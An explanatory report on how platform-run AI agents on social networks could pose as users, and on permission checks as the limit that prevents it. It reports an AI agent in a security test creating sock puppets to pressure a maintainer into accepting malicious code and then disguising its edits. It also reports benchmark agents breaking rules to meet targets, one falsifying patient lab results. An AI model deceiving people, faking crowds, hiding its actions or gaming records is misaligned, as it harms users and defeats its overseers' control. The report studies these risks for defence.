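# Limiting what platform-operated AI agents can do, to prevent inauthentic participation

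## What is a platform-operated AI agent, and when is its participation inauthentic?

A platform-operated AI agent is an AI system that a social media company runs and that can act on the company's own service, for instance by posting, replying to users or messaging them. For example, the Meta AI account on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, answers questions when users tag it. A bot that a user or outside developer runs on Threads is not platform-operated, even if it uses the same language model. Social media companies have long used automated systems to rank posts and catch spam, but systems that post under their own names are newer. Meta gave AI characters profiles on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, and the chatbot Grok now answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter.

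These systems vary in how much they plan. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls a language model system an agent insofar as it can plan and act towards goals in complex environments with limited human input. An account that answers when someone calls on it fits this definition only loosely. It still counts as platform-operated because the company uses software to communicate with users through an account on its own service, and could put a more autonomous system behind that account without changing what users see.

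An agent's action space is the set of actions it is technically able to take. An agent that can post and reply but not open accounts has a small one. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, has a far larger one. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Muse AI Launch* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the services Muse can reach include Instagram, Threads, Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace, as well as email and calendars. Users choose which services to connect and whether Muse may only read or also make changes, so its action space varies by user.

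A behavioural target is a measured change in what users do that the operator wants the agent to cause, such as five per cent more replies per post. A target can also be non-commercial, such as fewer hostile comments in a discussion group.

Inauthentic participation is activity that misleads users about who or what is taking part, how many are taking part, or on whose behalf. For example, an agent participates inauthentically if it poses as a retired nurse in a thread about hospital waiting times. Automation alone does not make participation inauthentic, since an account named Weather Bot that posts the forecast every morning does not mislead users.

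### Three things a user can get wrong

An agent deceives users about being human when they take it for a person. It usually does this by speaking through a persona, an invented identity with a name, a biography or a life experience. Readers then give its words a weight that only experience would justify. For example, they trust advice on caring for a parent with dementia more when it seems to come from someone who has done it.

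Users can also misjudge how many participants are speaking. The standard way to mislead them is with sock puppets, extra accounts that look like independent participants but are controlled by someone already involved. Suppose a company wants a quiet group to talk more, so its agent opens six accounts that argue about a football transfer, and members join what looks like a lively debate. Labeling all six accounts as AI would not fully fix this, because members could still think that six separate systems had reached their views independently, when one system wrote all the posts from those accounts.

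An agent can deceive users about whose interests it serves without using a persona or a second account. For example, a user asks a clearly marked assistant for background on a news story. The agent picks the answer most likely to keep her scrolling, and she takes it for the most accurate answer available. She knows that she is dealing with software and which company runs it, but not what the agent is optimizing for. An account label may keep users from mistaking the agent for a human, but it doesn't prevent this deception.

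Users who see Meta's name on an account can work out that it serves Meta in crude cases, such as when an assistant recommends the company's own products. The name is less helpful when the company offers the account as neutral help, because users who know the operator still don't know what the operator measures. The influence can also be slight in any one exchange. Kapoor and colleagues expect that agents under a platform's control could nudge users through dialogue, or steer them by expressing approval and disapproval of their tastes and decisions. They are predicting where the technology leads and report no case of this.

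### The company as its own gatekeeper

When an outside developer runs a bot on a social network, the company that owns the network issues the bot's account, limits how fast it can act, decides how widely to show its posts, and suspends it if it breaks the rules on fake accounts.

Platforms do run these checks, but clumsily. In October 2026 Meta's automated defences took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a US protest movement, on a national day of demonstrations. The coalition said the account was down for about 90 minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Finally Explains No Kings Suspension as AI Tool Triggers Bot Alarm*, Meta's head of communications traced the alarm to a tool associated with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had read profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate. Meta called the suspension a mistake and apologised, but did not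 identify who had operated the tool.

When a platform company owns the agent, the same firm requests access and grants it. Meta decides whether its own agent gets an account, and how many. It sets the agent's rate limit and can exempt the agent from any alarm it would trigger. It also ranks the agent's posts against everyone else's.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why a platform is badly placed to regulate itself. They classify intermediaries by whether they represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go between several, as a matchmaker does; whether they advance their own interests or those of the people they serve; and whether they only carry messages or also shape what the parties can do. On their analysis, today's platforms are go-betweens that pursue their own interests and shape nearly everything about the interactions they carry, including how attention is distributed and what rules users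 must obey. They use the term "platform agents" for language model agents that platform companies control and design to act in the companies' interests. Such agents would inherit the platforms' position.

Kapoor and colleagues' term overlaps with "platform-operated agent" but doesn't mean the same thing. Their definition includes the company's self-interest, whereas "platform-operated" specifies only who runs the system, not its purpose. They also mostly have in mind a personal concierge like Muse, which browses and shops for its user, rather than an account that posts in a feed.

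The argument also applies to the feed, and in one respect it is stronger there. One objection to it is that other businesses might obstruct platform agents with technical barriers on their websites or restrictive licensing terms. On the company's own network, there is no outside website to block the agents.

A company with no independent gatekeeper on its service still faces outside pressure. Kapoor and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model for rules that would require transparency and external audits from large platforms, but note that the United States has largely held back from such regulation. Users and journalists can also force a company to withdraw an agent, as they did with Meta in January 2025, but they act only after the agent is in place.

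### Meta's AI profiles, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Meta announced 28 AI characters for its messaging apps, each with its own interests and personality. Celebrities, including Snoop Dogg, played some of them, according to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023). The characters also had Facebook and Instagram profiles that people could follow. In its launch post for the profiles, Meta (2023) stated that it managed both the profiles and their pictures.

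People of Color in Tech's *Meta Deletes AI Characters After Backlash Over Racist Profiles* (2025) reports that Meta deleted the celebrity characters in July 2024 and left the others up. By the end of that year, the remaining profiles had not posted for several months, although users could still chat with them.

Meta's 2023 AI profiles drew attention again after Connor Hayes, then the company's vice-president of product for generative AI, gave an interview to the Financial Times. In the story, published on 27 December 2024, he said Meta expected AIs to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". They would have biographies and profile pictures and would generate and share content, with the aim of making Meta's apps "more entertaining and engaging". Users who read this found the 2023 profiles and took them for the start of the plan. Images of the profiles spread across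 social media on 3 January 2025, according to Sherry in *Meta Deleted Its Controversial AI Profiles. Here's Why*.

The most widely shared profile was Liv, whose biography described her as a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller" and promised the "realest source for life's ups & downs". The profiles were labeled "AI managed by Meta". Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked the Liv chatbot about its origins and posted screenshots of its answers. In one answer, according to Fortune (2025), the chatbot listed ten white men among its creators. In another, reported in Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), it said its creators admitted that they "lacked diverse references".

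A language model generated these answers, so they are poor evidence about who worked on the project, though many readers treated them as confessions. The chatbot behind another character, "Grandpa Brian", told a CNN reporter that its makers had drawn on interviews with retirees at a New York nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom, but GZERO Media notes that no such organisation exists.

Liv is a mixed case when measured against the three deceptions. Anyone who read the label knew that the profile was software and that Meta ran it. But the biography claimed two children and a lifetime of experience as the reason to trust what followed. The Grandpa Brian chatbot went further and gave a false account of its origins when asked directly. A label on the profile does not stop a persona from misleading people in conversation. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Meta used the characters to fake a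 crowd.

Meta began deleting the profiles the same day. Its spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, said that Hayes had been describing a vision, not a new product, and that the accounts came from the 2023 test and had been managed by humans. She said Meta was removing them to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them. Under that explanation, the problem was the bug rather than the use of an invented identity, such as the mother of two.

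### The Meta AI account on Threads

Sixteen months later Meta launched another AI account that users could not block, and this time nobody at the company called it a bug.

The model for it was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which has merged with X. People on X call on Grok by tagging it in a reply, most often to ask whether a post is true, and Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* observes that seemingly every viral post there attracts at least one such request. Grok's answers, including its failures, are public. The same article lists pro-Nazi rants, fawning praise for Musk and child abuse imagery, and adds that X has blamed some of the worst episodes on users who manipulated the chatbot. The praise for Musk shows how a labelled agent can raise doubts about whose interests it serves. Users knew Grok was a chatbot, but those who asked it about Musk had reason to wonder whether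 the answer favoured the owner, and they could not tell whether a design choice, a fault or other users' prompting had produced it.

On 12 May 2026, Meta updated *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a post about its new language model, to say that it was testing mentions of @meta.ai in Threads posts and replies in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Social Media Today reported that people there with public accounts could tag @meta.ai and get a text-only answer, which anyone on Threads could read through the @meta.ai profile. Such an answer is a summoned reply, meaning that the account posts it only because a user mentioned the account first. Meta AI also publishes its own posts in the five countries, so the agent's action space is not limited to summoned replies.

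Only users in the test countries could tag the account, but everyone on Threads could see it, and users soon noticed that it lacked the block option found on other accounts. Some reported it for spam, which normally leads to an offer to block the account, but the block did not take effect. "Users cannot block Meta AI" became the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts by the platform's own count, according to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*. Later, the topic no longer appeared in the trends shown to the Engadget reporter or to Peters (2026), who wrote *Meta won't let you block its AI account on Threads*. Neither reporter established why, and trends can fade without anyone's intervention.

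Christine Pai, a Meta spokesperson, told Peters that people who wanted fewer Meta AI replies could mute or hide them, or mark any of the account's posts "Not interested". She did not say why Meta had left out the block button. Hayes, whose 2024 interview had set off the earlier row, was by then the head of Threads, and people posted angry replies under his posts too.

The difference between muting and blocking matters more for an agent like this than for an ordinary account. Muting changes what one user sees, but a stranger can still tag @meta.ai beneath that user's post and bring the agent into the conversation. Meta's remedy is to let the post's author hide the agent's reply after it appears. Meta presented muting as a way to see less of the account in a user's own feed, but The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) reports that the agent's own posts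 keep appearing there.

Users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of Threads, can block its AI assistant account, and many have. It became the second most blocked account there, behind only Vice President JD Vance's, before it had published anything beyond an introduction. Bluesky's users may be unusually hostile to AI, so the ranking does not predict what would happen on Threads, but it does show how much a block button can reduce the reach of a company's agent.

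On 27 July 2026 Meta opened private messaging with Meta AI to all Threads users. Users start the conversation in private chat, so this part of the product caused little trouble. Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* confirmed that the public test was still running in the same five countries and that users still could not block the account. News coverage from August 2026 onwards reports no change on either point.

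None of this amounts to inauthentic participation, because the account bears the company's name and doesn't pose as a person or a crowd. The coverage offers no evidence either way on whether the "context" it supplies favours Meta's interests. But Threads lets users block other accounts, and Meta exempted its own agent, which is a concrete example of the gatekeeper problem.

### Evidence of covert agents

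There is little public evidence that any platform's own agent has secretly posed as users to meet a target, and the reporting on Meta's two ventures contains none. The closest thing to an accusation is a remark Sherry quotes from an X user, who suggested that Meta wanted AI accounts to inflate engagement and "mask their declining numbers" from advertisers. That was a guess, and it fits the profiles poorly, because they had been silent for months and had Meta's name on them. The coverage also mentions no numerical target for either the profiles or the Threads account. Hayes's phrase about entertaining and engaging apps describes only a general business aim.

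The lack of known cases should be less reassuring than it would be for bots run by outsiders, because the platform holds the records that would settle a suspicion, such as who opened an account, from which machine, and what software writes its posts. A company can use these records to investigate outsiders and publish what it finds, but it would have to report itself if the agent were its own. A covert case would therefore more likely come to light through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's audit.

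## Why would an agent given an engagement target pretend to be a user?

An agent may pose as a user because posing raises the number its operator wants to raise. Suppose a company runs an agent in an online gardening group and tells it to increase replies per post. The company counts replies but does not record why members replied or who they thought they were answering, so a reply to a false story counts as much as a reply to a true one.

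People respond to someone who seems to be a peer. If the agent posts a list of blight-resistant tomatoes under the company's name, a few members may thank it. If it writes that it lost its whole crop last summer and asks what everyone else did, members have someone to console and advise. People also respond to apparent crowds, because a thread with ten participants looks more worth joining than an empty one. The agent can make up the story about the crop, and if it can open accounts, it can also pose as the other nine participants.

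Whether the agent pretends to be a user depends on how the company improves its results. The company might use an optimiser, which is any process that tries out options and keeps those that score best. For example, it might generate many posts, see which ones draw replies and train the model to write more like them. An agent that plans might compare several routes to its target and take the most promising one. Employees might also test two versions of the agent and keep the one with better numbers. In all three cases, pretending to be a user wins if it scores higher, unless the scoring penalises deception, and a score that only counts replies does not.

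An agent can pretend to be a user without anyone intending the deception. The engineers may want a livelier group and never think about personas. The model doesn't need a goal of misleading anyone either, because training can reinforce phrases like "I lost mine too" whether or not the model represents why they work. Language models readily produce such phrases because they learn from text that people wrote, which is full of first-person experience. Even an agent that a company scores on calmer discussion could post as several good-natured members who agree with one another.

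### Training a model on likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience and checked how else the training changed them. Anyone can download and modify both models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For the posts, El and Zou prompted the models to write text "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

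Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the audience as 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two posts about each article. Each character then wrote its thoughts about both and chose the one it would "like".

El and Zou turned these choices into training in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the post that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other post. They then adjusted the model to minimise

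loss = −log π(m | a)

averaged over the articles. Here a is the article, m is the preferred post with its reasoning, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model assigns to m after reading a. The formula has no term for accuracy. If a post with an invented figure wins the vote, training makes that kind of post more likely. The other method, text feedback, adds a term for each character's written thoughts, so that the model also learns to predict what the audience will think of a post. Either method took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, which any platform could afford.

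GPT-4o then read posts about 1,024 articles that the models had not trained on, and flagged posts with numbers that did not appear in the source article. El and Zou call this disinformation, though the check covers only unsupported figures. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post said 80. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and disagreed with two.

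The paper's most striking result comes from Qwen trained with text feedback, which gained 7.5% in engagement while producing 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure means that simulated users preferred the trained model's post in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Most posts still followed the instruction to stay faithful, but training nearly tripled the share flagged as disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

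El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, describing each member only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The results for social media posts were mixed.

| Audience | Model and training method | Wins against untrained model | Posts with unsupported figures, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% to 3.97% | +139.2% |
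| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% to 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 2.70% to 2.38% | −11.9% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% to 4.79% | +77.4% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 55.1% | 5.86% to 4.39% | −25.1% |
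| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% to 5.66% | −3.4% |

After training, the models won over the audience in all eight cases, but unsupported figures became more common in only three. Llama started with a high rate of unsupported figures, which fell every time. Qwen with text feedback ended at 4.79% for both audiences, so its increases of 188.6% and 77.4% differ only because the starting rates did. The untrained model had not been exposed to either audience, which suggests that the difference between its starting rates of 1.66% and 2.70% is mostly chance. The 188.6% figure is therefore unreliable on its own.

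Among the other harms, misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language in campaign speeches rose more consistently, increasing on average with either audience. The absolute changes were often small. With the first audience, text feedback raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches and its rate of populist language from 23.0% to 25.0% of speeches. The headline numbers for these tasks also combine different training runs. For sales, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback.

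Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones here. They saw two posts but not the article behind them, so they had little chance of catching a wrong death toll. They also could not look anything up, read other people's corrections or unfollow an account that had misled them before. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who have outside knowledge, might penalise fabrication and so weaken the effect. They tested one of their models on people, but only for sales. The 38 participants chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulation's 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers resembled real ones when choosing between product descriptions, but it doesn't show that real readers would reward an invented casualty figure.

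The experiment also did not test whether models would adopt personas. The models wrote single posts and could not open accounts, and El and Zou did not count how often a model claimed to have a human life. But they do show that training on approval can favour content that the prompt forbids. The usual commercial safeguards would not necessarily prevent this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but let them train the model to win likes on social media.

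### Upvotes on a network of agents

Some evidence from a live network suggests that AI agents change what they post after they receive approval. MoltBook is a discussion site where only AI agents can post and vote, while humans watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 148,000 agents and about a million posts from the site's first month, January to February 2026, along with the upvotes that add up to each agent's score, or karma.

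Among agents with at least one upvoted post, those with the most karma made about 60% of their posts after their most popular one. That share fell steadily to about 35% near the middle of the karma ranking, and below that the figures were too erratic to interpret. So the increase in posting appears only among popular agents. Even for them, frequent posting could be the cause of popularity rather than the result, since an agent that keeps posting has more chances to collect karma.

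Feng and colleagues also measured how closely agents kept to their stated characters by scoring the similarity in meaning between each agent's posts and its description of itself. Among 9,214 agents with enough text to compare, the average similarity score fell from 0.345 before an agent's most popular post to 0.256 after it. About 71% of the agents moved away from their descriptions, and this drift was most common among those whose top post had earned the most upvotes.

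Approval may not have caused this drift. On average, agents also strayed from their descriptions over their first week, with the score (which here includes comments) falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Posts for a single token-trading scheme made up 57.2% of the dataset, and more than 350,000 of them appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that joined this craze after its own most popular post would seem to have drifted because of its upvotes. Humans may also have been involved, since Feng and colleagues cite research that traced many of the site's viral episodes to people.

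A platform might give its agent a fixed, harmless character and expect the agent to keep to it. On MoltBook, though, an agent's description of itself poorly predicted what it posted, especially after its posts became popular. This finding is only indirectly relevant to agents pretending to be users, because leaving a stated character differs from inventing a human one, and MoltBook had no human participants to fool.

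### Invented identities in a security test

The clearest recent example of an AI agent inventing people comes from a cyber security test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cyber security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet.

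In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, so it created several sock puppets and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

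Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to finish a difficult task. As in the gardening group, success depended on how a person responded, apparent supporters might change that response, and the task carried no penalty for inventing them. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because until then it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

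This was a cyber test, and the agent had no engagement target. AISI had also created unusual conditions by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was fictional.

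The behaviour was less widespread than the count of 19 suggests. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and most of these were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Companies that invented their own users

Companies filled their own services with fake users well before language models could do this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against several of these companies.

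JDI Dating, based in England, ran 18 dating websites where people could set up a profile for free but had to pay $10 to $30 a month to answer messages. According to the FTC (2014), new members immediately began to get messages that seemed to come from people nearby who wanted to meet them. Almost all of these messages came from profiles that JDI had generated by computer. The company called them "Virtual Cupids" and marked them with a small icon that users were unlikely to notice, let alone understand. The FTC said that the fake profiles led many users to buy subscriptions. JDI paid $616,165 to settle the case and did not admit wrongdoing (ABA Journal, *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*).

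Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had an incentive to hide how few of its users were women. The law firm ZwillGen cites the FTC's figure that 16 million of its 19 million users were men. Staff created 24,414 fake female profiles and used them to talk to members, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the FTC's complaint. The FTC (2016) alleged that these "engager profiles" were meant to turn users into paying members. The company shut them down in the United States in 2014, but Fortune (2016) reports that some American users were still exchanging messages with automated profiles from abroad until late 2015. The operators paid $1.6 million to settle federal and state charges over both the fake profiles and a huge data breach.

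The NGL Labs case is the most directly linked to engagement. NGL ran an app, popular with teenagers, that let users invite anonymous messages from their friends and followers. According to the FTC, the app attracted little interest at first. In 2022 NGL began sending its users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did". Users could pay up to $9.99 a week to learn who had written to them, but those who paid got only hints, such as the time of the message and the type of phone.

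Besides selling subscriptions, the fake messages apparently kept people using the app. The FTC (2024) quotes a founder who wrote that people were sharing their links every day "and all they get is fake questions". NGL and its two founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The proposed order also barred them from misrepresenting who had sent a message.

A similar app, Sendit, faces the same accusation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that its operator, Iconic Hearts, wrote many of the provocative messages that young users thought were from their friends, then sold those users subscriptions to find out who had sent the messages. The FTC says that when a user paid to identify the sender of a fake message, the company gave a false answer. The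 FTC still listed the case as pending in November 2025.

These allegations come from complaints, and the first three cases settled without a trial to test them. The cases also can't show how common the practice is, because the FTC looks for companies that break the law. All four companies charged users directly, and users encountered the fake person just before the payment page. A social network funded by advertising has no such page, although it does earn more when people stay longer.

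Even so, the JDI and NGL cases are the best evidence here that simulated peers can change what real users do. JDI's members paid to reply to people who did not exist, and NGL's users kept coming back for questions that none of their friends had asked.

### Misuse, odd conditions or a general tendency?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AI agents tend to pose as users. The executives at JDI and NGL chose to deceive people, so those cases are misuse. AISI's agents had their filters off and sometimes faced a task that looked impossible. El and Zou used small models and a simulated audience, and one of their two models invented fewer figures after training.

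The sceptic is right about frequency. Nobody in these studies and cases measured how often a platform's own agent made up a person when it had an engagement target and its normal safeguards were on, so any claim that such agents usually deceive is a guess.

Despite the charge of misuse, the FTC cases are useful as evidence about users, even if they show nothing about the character of AI agents. NGL's executives intended to deceive, but users came back because they thought a friend was curious about them, and they would have done so whoever had sent the message and for whatever reason. An automated system that tried out different messages and counted returning users would have found the same response.

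The point about test conditions is more serious if a platform would not recreate them, but in some respects it easily could. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and a company sets something like a near-impossible task when it tells an agent to get more replies from a group whose members have lost interest. The filters that AISI switched off are designed to stop cyber attacks, not to block a story about tomatoes. AISI also warns of harm from capable agents that work inside an organisation with privileged access, and a platform-operated agent fits that description if its owner lets it open accounts at will.

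Other conditions on a real platform could discourage an agent from lying. Real users can find out that an agent has lied to them, and they get angry, as they did over Meta's AI profiles. A company that judged its agent on whether people were still using the service a year later might find that false personas lowered the score. El and Zou's results for Llama fit this more hopeful view, since they show that optimisation doesn't always increase falsehood. But this protects users only if they discover the lie and the company measures for long enough to capture their reaction. If a company scores its agent on this week's replies, a lie that users discover next year won't lower the score, and competition with other platforms may encourage companies to measure by the week.

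A platform has reason to limit its agent even if agents have no general tendency to pretend to be users, because a false persona could sometimes be the best-scoring option and the agent might find it. Platforms are also in a position to replace much of this argument with data. A company could give its agent a reply target in a closed test group, let it create accounts, and count how often it invents a member.

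## How does a limit on actions work, and how does it differ from an instruction?

A company that doesn't want its agent to invent members of a gardening group can instruct it not to, or remove its ability to do so. An instruction is a line in the prompt, such as "Never pretend to be a person". The model processes this line along with the rest of the prompt, including the goal of getting more replies, and may weigh one against the other.

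A limit works outside the model. The agent may still try to open an account called Rosie, but its request goes to a permission check, which is ordinary software that allows or refuses each action. If the check refuses, the account isn't created. The agent's reasons make no difference because the check doesn't use them.

### One request, step by step

A language model acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. To post a comment, the model writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs, such as the thread and the text. The company can put a check between the model's request and the software that carries it out.

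Suppose the gardening agent submits a request to promote an angry post about hosepipes so that more members see it. The check reads the type of action (a promotion), its parameters (which post, and for how long) and the identity behind the request, which it takes from a credential and not from anything the agent writes about itself. It also looks up the identity's history, such as how many promotions it has made today. The check then applies its rules and allows the request, refuses it or queues it for an employee to decide. In each case it logs the request and the result.

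The rules for such an agent might look like this invented set:

| Requested action | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a member | The member tagged the agent, and the agent has not yet answered | Allow |
| Post a question | It comes from the agent's labelled account | Allow |
| Promote a post | Fewer than 20 promotions so far today | Queue for approval |
| Open an account | None | Refuse |
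| Anything else | None | Refuse |

The last row makes the table an allow-list, so the agent can do only what the table permits. If engineers add a tool for voice messages, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. With a list of forbidden actions, the agent could use the new tool immediately, and engineers would have to foresee every misuse.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a check of this kind for language model agents. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids calls to it based on their parameters. For example, rules can let an agent send Slack messages only to a user called alice. The software applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

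### Identity and credentials

Rules about what an account may do achieve little if the agent can choose which account it uses. An agent with six accounts, each capped at ten posts a day, can post 60 times a day. The company therefore gives the agent one fixed service identity, and the check ties every request to that identity.

The agent also must not hold credentials that work without the check. If it has an administrator's password or a key to the servers that publish posts, it can send requests directly to those servers and bypass the check. It is safer to keep those credentials with the check and give the agent a token that only the check accepts.

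Several recent designs tie permissions to credentials in this way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the trusted and untrusted parts of an agent separate access tokens, which determine what each part can do. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, removes forbidden tools from the list before the list reaches the model, and checks again when the model calls a tool, in case that tool wasn't on the list. The proxy's own processing took about 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request for the tool list, which is too little delay to justify leaving it out.

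Uppala's proxy can't help if someone steals the key that signs the tokens, or if the agent passes its task to a second agent with broader permissions. A social media company could easily create the second problem. If its gardening agent isn't allowed to promote posts but can send requests to an advertising agent that is, the gardening agent could still get posts promoted.

### Who may change the rules

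A fixed table would be too rigid for many tasks, so Shi and colleagues let a language model propose changes to the rules as the agent works. A separate program then compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's action space can therefore shrink but never grow, even if someone has tricked the model that proposes the changes.

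The tests of Progent used planted instructions, such as an emailed request to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The success rate of one standard set of these attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had set the system to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

This is good evidence that a check can stop an outsider from hijacking an agent. The tests did not cover an agent that looks for its own way to reach a target, so the evidence for that case is weaker. The guarantee also depends on who approves expansions. On a social network, the approver could be the team whose results depend on the agent's reply count.

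### Shielding

Security engineers controlled software with permission checks long before language models. A database, for instance, blocks a program from reading records it isn't permitted to see, rather than relying on the program to avoid them. In research on agents that learn, the idea goes back to shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted from earlier work on enforcing safety rules while a system runs.

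In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a program that engineers compute in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, it should interfere only when an action could lead to a violation. Uppala's proxy resembles the first kind of shield when it filters the list of tools and the second when it checks a call, but it blocks a bad call instead of correcting it.

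A shield also has to intervene before danger is immediate. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must keep it out of any situation from which it can no longer stop in time. Researchers are still making the method easier to apply. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the shield once, before training, and demonstrates it in small grid worlds where the agent must avoid lava or a pursuer.

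Permission checks for language model agents mostly don't predict consequences in this way, because nobody can model how a gardening group will react to 50 promoted arguments as well as engineers can model how a car brakes. A check on a social network therefore evaluates requests largely one at a time, and its record of past actions is the main protection against harm that builds up gradually.

### How well do instructions hold?

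Models often follow instructions, particularly when no other influence conflicts with them. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for a week on MoltBook, the discussion site for AI agents. One of them, Oracle, had instructions to speak rarely and never ask questions. It averaged nine words per post or comment, and its measured question rate was zero.

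Instructions fail more often when obeying them means missing a goal. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still lacked a signature. An agent that followed the rule had to stop and report back. The researchers put the rule in either an internal document or the user's request. In half the runs, they also told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work when it stopped early.

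| Where the rule stood | Broken without pressure to finish | Broken with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure to finish broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared in front of them before they used any work tool. In a sample of 98 such runs, they had written the rule down in their reasoning 87 times. A company that relies on an instruction should at least put it in the request itself, because it has much less effect in a policy document that the agent merely reads.

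The averages hide large differences between models. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread when rules in the prompt conflicted with a performance target. In the updated version of that test, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no intentional violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20, from the model family behind X's chatbot, committed them in 62.8%.

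Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT went from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. A platform that replaces its agent's model can't assume the new one will follow the old instructions, whereas a permission check blocks the same calls from any model.

In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the originals data entry errors. It had instructions to recruit only patients who met the criteria, but it also had permission to edit their records. Read-only access would have prevented the edits.

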